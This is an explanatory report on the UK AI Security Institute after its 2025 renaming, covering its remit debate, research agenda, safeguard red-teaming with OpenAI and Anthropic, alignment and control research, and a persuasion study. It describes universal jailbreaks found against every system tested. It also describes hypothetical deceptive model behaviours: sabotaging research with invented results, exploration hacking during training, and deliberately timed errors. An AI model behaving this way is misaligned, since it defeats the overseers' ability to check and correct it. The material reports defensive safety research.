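# The UK AI Security Institute's research and publications after its renaming in 2025

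## What did the new name change, and how did observers read it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests advanced AI systems and studies ways to make them safer. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took its present name on 14 February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) throughout 2025. The government broke up that department in July 2026 and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), is moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator. AI companies give it access to their models, often before release, but no law requires them to, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed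 out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

A few terms recur in the institute's work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring what people ask. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so that they do not attempt harm.

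### The announcement of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They set up a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, as a partner in assessing the risks of frontier AI.

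Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and went further than the press release in two respects. He had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The launch had focused almost entirely on hostile people, but Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". Researchers call this danger loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts harmfully and people can no longer correct or stop it.

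Official accounts differ on whether anything had changed. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said on the day of the renaming. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better match for priorities the team had "always focussed on". But that December the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), "We've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Beaumont had joined only a few months earlier, so he did not have long experience of the institute to draw on. Both descriptions can be true, because a remit can shrink on paper while staff continue the same projects, provided they were doing little work in the areas removed.

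There is some evidence that this happened with bias. Bias was formally part of the institute's remit. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the founding goal of exploring "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Yet the AI Security Institute's list of its blog posts and reports has no title about bias between February 2024 and the renaming. The titles from that year concern tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, testing software, arguments for the safety of AI systems, and whether people want AI to behave like a person. Titles are only a rough guide to the institute's work, but these give no sign that ministers closed down a large programme on bias.

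### The readings and the replies

Critics most often complained that the government had abandoned its work on social harms. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* printed the response of Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society. Birtwistle called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He argued that the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment remained, and doubted that the government still had a plan for these harms if AISI was not to deal with them. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.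 Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the same paper that the move was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly worried that the most powerful internet platforms would make the decisions about the data used to train AI models.

Kyle answered that the department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. This only partly answers Birtwistle's question about whether a plan existed. As Kyle described them, neither scheme involves testing frontier models before release, which AISI's access to companies makes possible.

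Birtwistle and Kyle both cited the International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Birtwistle pointed to its evidence of well-established harms from bias and discrimination, while Kyle pointed to the possibility that the models themselves could be dangerous. Because the report covers both, its evidence did not settle which a government institute should study, and excluding bias was a political choice about priorities.

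The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, had a different suspicion. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Major AI companies had just announced that they would bring their models into such uses. Khlaaf argued that the models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to these systems being declared safe too early. She called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

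Kyle's letter describes Dstl's role more narrowly. AISI's scientists work with the laboratory to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that has good uses but could also help someone make a weapon. This is a different job from clearing models for use by the armed forces, which the announcement did not assign to AISI. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer, because AISI needs the companies' consent to see their models. The press release announcing the new name also announced a partnership to bring AI into public services between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

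Several journalists saw US influence in the new name. In the week of the renaming, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took this as a hint that Britain, like the US, would pursue innovation without the restraint of regulation. Jackson discussed the change alongside US Vice President J.D. Vance's attack on "excessive regulation" in Paris. The government said it refused to sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left harder questions about national security unaddressed. It denied that alignment with the US played any part in the decision.

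Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the fullest version of this argument nine months later in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She wrote that the two governments were "in the process of erasing the vernacular and expertise of AI safety altogether". Her evidence on vocabulary is good. AISI's public materials had dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and had replaced "societal impacts" with "the obscure 'societal resilience'", as she put it. The UK and the US had also proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, but other members rejected it. By late December, however, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a title without the word "safety", and Beaumont listed the change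 among the year's achievements.

The case that the UK was aligning itself with Washington is weaker when judged by its actions rather than its words. Britain renamed its institute four months before the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rachovitsa herself records that the US stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the UK helped to lead both. The new name also didn't win lasting favour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

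The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented the change as a new label for the same work. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in the UK government's press release. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, agreed in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, but as a criticism. Bhatti wrote that the rebrand "achieves little" because AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Because Bhatti had no reason to help Hogarth, their agreement is some evidence that the focus stayed the same, and the list of earlier publications supports them both. Their account leaves out the loss of a commitment, however. Until February 2025 campaigners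 could hold AISI to Sunak's promise on bias, even if the institute had done little about it, but after that they no longer could.

Assessments from 2026 still disagree about the direction of the change. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests of AI can and cannot verify, groups the renaming with the American one and with the changing themes of the international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It says that each step had its own cause, but that together they led away from checking for catastrophic risk before release "as the dominant public frame". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, says the new name reflects "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security. The institute's director reported the reverse, and the entry also gives the wrong month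 for the renaming, so it deserves little weight.

The argument in *Position* fits early 2025 better than late 2026, when catastrophic risk was again prominent in public statements. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The government was also considering how to protect essential services against loss of control. At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

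Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing that same month, said little about the name. They judged AISI "highly effective" but worried about its lack of legal power, which ministers had shown little interest in changing. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no further commitment. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began from the same principle when a question in the House of Lords raised binding regulatory functions in October 2025.

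### The research agenda as a first test

Anyone could check these readings against *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the announcement. The agenda divides the institute's work into six risk domains, two programmes on measurement and three on "solutions".

| Part | Programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber misuse | AI help with attacks on computer systems |
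| Risks | Dual-use science | Misuse of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks |
| Risks | Criminal misuse | AI help with a range of crimes |
| Risks | Autonomous systems | AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight |
| Risks | Societal resilience | Effects of wide deployment on the economy and society |
| Risks | Human influence | Manipulation, persuasion and deception of people |
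| Measurement | Science of evaluations | Accuracy and statistical quality of tests |
| Measurement | Capabilities post-training | Drawing out a model's full ability, so that tests do not understate it |
| Solutions | Safeguard analysis | Whether attackers can get past a model's protections |
| Solutions | Control | Monitoring and restricting models that might cause harm |
| Solutions | Alignment | Preventing models from attempting harm in the first place |

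Rachovitsa defines AI security as the protection of models, systems and infrastructure from external threats and malicious actors, and concludes that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". By that definition, however, three of the agenda's eleven programmes (autonomous systems, control and alignment) are largely safety research, because they deal with harm that starts in the model itself. AISI's researchers planned, for instance, to measure whether models tend to preserve themselves or to subvert the controls on them.

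She also thought the agenda left "little leeway" for work on societal resilience and human influence, but each has a programme with its own methods and list of future questions. Human influence was an existing line of work that continued after the renaming and produced AISI's large study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* at the end of the year. AISI described societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025", the same year in which critics saw the institute leaving research on social effects. The programme covers people's overreliance on AI, instability when many AI agents interact in markets, economic threats from changes in the labour market, and the mass spread of AI-generated content.

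The critics were right about bias, though. None of the institute's programmes deals with it, and discrimination is missing from the risks listed under societal resilience. The closest the institute comes is a plan to focus on sectors where people meet AI in ways "that they cannot necessarily control or consent to", which could well describe a biased decision about someone's benefits or liberty. The institute's criteria for choosing subjects help to explain the gap. They favour severe and widespread harm, threats to national security, and risks that the most advanced capabilities make worse. Bias often fails the last of these, however much harm it does, because quite simple software can produce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS predicts only marginally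 better than untrained volunteers, yet an investigation found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants.

The agenda has limits as evidence. AISI withheld the details of its dual-use science work, which covers chemistry and biology, and said its research was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and aims. This matters most for Khlaaf's reading, because the work with Dstl is in that domain and outsiders cannot inspect it. AISI also gave no staff numbers or budgets for the programmes, so readers can tell that the institute works on societal resilience, but not how many people work on it.

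### The criminal misuse team

The clearest addition in the announcement was the criminal misuse team. Crime already fell within AISI's remit, but it now had its own team and a partner ministry. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) shows that the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work in July, five months after Kyle announced the team.

The AI Security Institute's agenda described its first published method for testing whether AI models would help with crime. Staff worked with government partners to write requests for technical help, some openly harmful and others with possible innocent uses. One was for advice on embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. Staff reworded and repeated the requests to make a large dataset, which they used to test a variety of models. A language model then graded each answer as substantial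 help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text, allowed a single exchange, and measured whether a model complied, not whether its help would have made a criminal more effective. It gave no scores for any model.

The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, published in mid-2025, set out the team's wider approach. The team was most concerned about three developments: realistic synthetic audio, images and video; models that can plan and adapt an attack; and agents that could keep a criminal operation running without supervision. Its work, mostly still at the planning stage, was to map the stages of a crime at which AI helps most, test models at those stages with specialists playing the criminal, study anonymised records of how people use AI, and look for interventions. In early 2026 AISI published a framework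 for measuring how far text models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

AISI's most concrete results of the year came from its work on child sexual abuse material. Reports of AI-generated material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Making such images is a crime in every circumstance, so developers could not lawfully check whether their own models would produce them. AISI helped shape legislation, introduced in November 2025, that would let the government authorise a small number of organisations to run this test under strict conditions.

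On 17 December the institute and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, published a protocol for companies that build or host AI models. According to the institute's accompanying post, *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol includes principles for designing models that are hard to misuse, steps for hosting platforms such as monitoring and access controls, and a list of unsolved technical problems, including how to detect abuse images reliably in training data. The institute wrote that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machine.

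## How did the institute try to make AI systems safer?

Three programmes in AISI's research agenda aim to make AI systems safer: safeguards, control and alignment. People already try to misuse AI models and companies already defend against them, so AISI's staff can attack those defences and report which attacks succeed. They have much less to attack when the danger is a model that might one day work against its own developers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that AISI split its original safety team into several because of this difference.

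### Attacking the companies' safeguards

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both companies had an interest in showing that the work had gone well. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI welcomed the accounts and added few details, but stressed that the testing had benefited from access to tools and information the companies keep private.

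In May 2025, AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). These included protections in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests so that AISI could examine others separately.

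AISI's team of red-teaming and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it is meant to refuse. The team attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the team attacked again. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that merited detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material in or out unchecked.

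OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak against the full system required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings while developing one. A real attacker who set off that many would probably lose their account before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off its banning system for the testers.

The test results are hard to translate into real-world risk. The testers knew how the safeguards worked and could fail as often as they liked, so they found some weaknesses that an outsider would struggle to find. But there are many more outsiders, and once one finds a method that works, the rest can copy it.

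In OpenAI's account, CAISI rather than AISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that could take over the computer systems available to the agent during a session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also shared design documents, known vulnerabilities, its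 detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the two institutes found. One universal jailbreak exposed a broader problem, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. Anthropic credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so it is unclear how much AISI contributed.

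### How strong are the safeguards?

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, testers could extract forbidden information about as accurately as from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The jailbreaks took more work on some systems than on others.

The best-known comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an already public vulnerability. Breaking the second system's protections required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

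Two systems are not enough to establish a trend. In AISI's other tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. If AISI had chosen one of the weak recent systems as the second in its pair, it might have found no improvement. The institute acknowledged that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and types of misuse measured. The 40-fold difference is good evidence that a company can make its system much harder to jailbreak by investing in safeguards, but it doesn't show that companies in general have done so.

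Protection was also much weaker outside biology. Companies often build monitors for one kind of harmful request, and AISI suggested that biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer innocent requests resemble it. Models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were even harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. AISI saw some early promise in leaving harmful material out of the training data, though it was unsure how well this would work in practice.

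AISI found little sign that models became harder to attack as they became more capable. It compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with the company Gray Swan AI. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences.

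Safeguards may be worth having even if experts can always break them. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability found only in a few well-defended systems will later appear in cheaper ones with weaker protection. AISI argued that strong defences on the leading systems can delay cheap, widespread malicious use and give governments and others time to prepare.

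The safeguards team also worked on threats to the models themselves. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes one such threat, data poisoning, in which an attacker who controls some of a model's training data may be able to control what the model later does.

### Control, and the case for going beyond it

Companies design their misuse safeguards to stop people, not a model that is trying to get round them. Researchers in the field of AI control assume that a model may be hostile and look for monitoring, restrictions and human checks that would still work. They test these measures by having a red team play the hostile AI with the help of a stand-in model. No developer had such measures in place when AISI began this work, so its staff had to simulate them before they could attack them. Irving reported that by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were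 using control monitors.

AISI did not expect control to be reliable beyond a certain level of capability, because human auditors would be unable to keep up. More capable systems would also need alignment.

The day after the institute published its research agenda in May 2025, its alignment team explained its approach. The team would take a promising proposal and sketch a safety case for it, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Much of the evidence would not exist yet, so the team would leave gaps and try to turn each one into a precise problem in an established field, such as complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) or game theory. Specialists could then work on that problem without taking on all of alignment. The team thought there were already enough such problems to occupy ten times as many theorists.

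The institute chose to begin with honesty because a deceptive system can conceal the information people need to judge whether it is safe. People could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. The team also considered honesty easier to define and check than most other goals.

### Debate as a worked example

Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, which becomes difficult when the work is too advanced for a person to judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a solution called debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge and training rewards the winner. The debaters break the question into smaller ones and follow only the point in dispute, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. For example, if one system writes a long program and the other claims it has a fault, they could narrow their disagreement to which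 version of a software library the program uses, which a person can look up.

The weakness of this scheme is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can find the error. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong but cannot say where, and so cannot win. Researchers had already seen this in experiments with people.

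In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy that gives the two systems different jobs. The "prover" breaks its answer into subclaims, and the "estimator" only has to state how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can find, the estimator no longer needs to locate it. The estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover will have no reliable way to show which estimate is mistaken.

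They proved two results about this protocol. An honest prover can win if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, whether or not the argument is stable. However, the protocol will reject some true answers. An argument that fails if any one of fifty doubtful steps is slightly less likely than it seemed will lose even when it is correct. A program backed by many overlapping tests has a better chance, because no single test has to be decisive.

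An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem's definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, co-authors from the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. The correction modestly supports the alignment team's method, because a claim must be stated precisely before theorists can find and correct an error in it.

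Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would need to show. They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman system to do AI research, with the danger that it might sabotage the work by inventing results. The system would run in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, send back something like a research paper, and then have its environment reset. The developer would have to defend four claims:

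1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where no small group of decisions can do much damage. The argument therefore doesn't cover settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. If ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions made before the next round of training, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, then grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

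The largest gap concerns the first claim. A model might avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, a behaviour researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting this but no robust method. They also lacked evidence that human judges would be free of systematic mistakes, and they gave no evidence of stability. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for a system's alignment on this basis.

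Even a completed version would rest on what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system with some desired property given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The guarantee is usually a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Such a proof need not show that the required resources are practical to obtain, and it does not show that the training of a real neural network meets its assumptions. Resolution, a research nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, acknowledged that no such guarantee exists for neural networks and that it was not trying to prove one. Learning theory normally treats errors as random, but AISI warned that a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to make them, which would make an error rate of one in 10,000 a very different risk.

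Debate may not work, and one commenter on the alignment team's post expected it to fail. But the commenter thought many of the problems that research on debate had exposed were worth solving anyway, which is perhaps the best defence of the approach. Exploration hacking, for example, could also undermine other training methods.

### The Alignment Project and other grants

AISI needed money to get outside specialists working on these problems. On 30 July 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project, backed by more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and two British public funding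 bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The £15 million was a substantial sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But the alignment project was much smaller than ARIA's own £59 million programme on safeguarded AI.

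The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had brought total funding to £27 million. The projects span several disciplines, as the alignment team had hoped. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and both communicate in ordinary language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives, including what an AI system remembers or forgets, could keep it under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

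The Alignment Project has not had a second funding round. Ministers promised one for summer 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but AISI later called a similar programme that year "unlikely" in a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, and pointed researchers to other academic grants. The alignment team also lost senior people when Irving, Jacob Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and other colleagues left for Resolution, which is based in Berkeley, California, and continues the work on theory. Resolution's first grant, reported in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, was worth more than four times as much as the whole Alignment Project. AISI kept an alignment team, and in October 2026 its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a post leading its work on the risks of AI agents.

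Two of the project's backers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also submit their models to AISI for testing. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, and Transformer noted at the launch that Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, sat on OpenAI's board. When the institute was renamed, Khlaaf called for evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships, a concern that applies directly to this arrangement. In the project's favour, the grants support outside researchers, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI also reported that it could break every system it tested, which is unflattering to its backers. But it did not name the system it broke in 10 minutes, so the public cannot tell which company was responsible or whether it has since improved.

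AISI also ran two smaller schemes. One of them, the Systemic AI Safety grants, funds projects on the institutions and infrastructure that come to depend on AI. The government first announced the grants at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications and each awarded up to £200,000. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are studying how AI-enabled disinformation could provoke disorder after a security incident, and a University of Nottingham project is developing ways to investigate and learn from AI failures. Other projects deal with AI in judicial decisions, the skills of workers whose jobs are being automated, and the privacy risks of wearable devices. Several of these subjects are closer to the concerns of critics of the renaming than anything in the safeguards or alignment programmes.

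The Challenge Fund was the first scheme to open under the new name. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gives its budget as £5 million. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, and AISI's *Grants* says a member of the institute's staff would help shortlisted applicants develop their proposals. The fund opened on 5 March 2025 and closed to applications on 1 August. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement website, gives a contract date of 1 April 2026 but lists no recipients.

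## What did it find about AI's influence on people and society?

Researchers in AISI's human influence and societal resilience programmes ran experiments on political persuasion, surveyed the public about chatbots and tracked the tools that developers build for AI agents. Their largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It examined what makes a chatbot persuasive and how persuasive one could become.

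### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The researchers recruited UK adults online and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with statements about a political issue. Each person then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 models and rated the statements again. The model was told to argue for a fixed position, drawn from a politically balanced set of 707, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means people ended up an average of 10 points closer to the model's position than the control group did.

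The accepted manuscript lists 76,977 participants across three experiments, but a later copy of the abstract lists 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, which would mean many people took part more than once. Even the lower number is very large for research of this kind.

The experiments varied several features of the models to see which mattered most.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
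|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.62 |
| Reward modelling, open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Fact-heavy prompt instead of a basic one | 2.26 | 8.34 |

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more than size. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were 3.50 points apart, though the researchers believed they differed only in their post-training. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.19 points.

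Larger commercial models may not be more persuasive than smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness clearly increased with size among models they had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained, the estimated increase was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. AISI nevertheless wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that persuasiveness increased with size in both groups.

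Reward modelling uses a second model to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The method worked best on two open-weight Llama models from Meta. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaigner with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot without going through a company's safeguards.

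Personalisation had a much smaller effect. Giving some models details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point. This made it one of the weakest ways to make a chatbot more persuasive in these experiments, although fears about political microtargeting have been common since the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

A prompt telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers call the first prompt 27% more persuasive, which refers to the size of the shift in opinion, not the number of people who changed their minds. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values.

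Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. But the researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts could also change a reply's length or tone, which may account for some of the effect.

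To check the facts, the researchers had a language model with web search score 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy often fell as persuasion rose:

- With the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.
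- The same version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor.
- Reward modelling lowered the share by 2.22 points in the open-weight models.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to supply many facts gets more of them wrong. AISI's Trends Report also lists larger model size as a factor that reduces accuracy, but among models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate.

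A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings could shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made in conversations with those settings were inaccurate.

### How far the persuasion results carry

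The researchers paid their participants, which makes it hard to predict what would happen in an election. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns, so many must have found them interesting. A campaign, though, would first have to get voters to open the chat. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and AISI's experiments measured only acceptance. According to PsyPost's report on that framework, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, few voters can be drawn into talking to a political chatbot, which greatly reduces the effect such chatbots have outside experiments.

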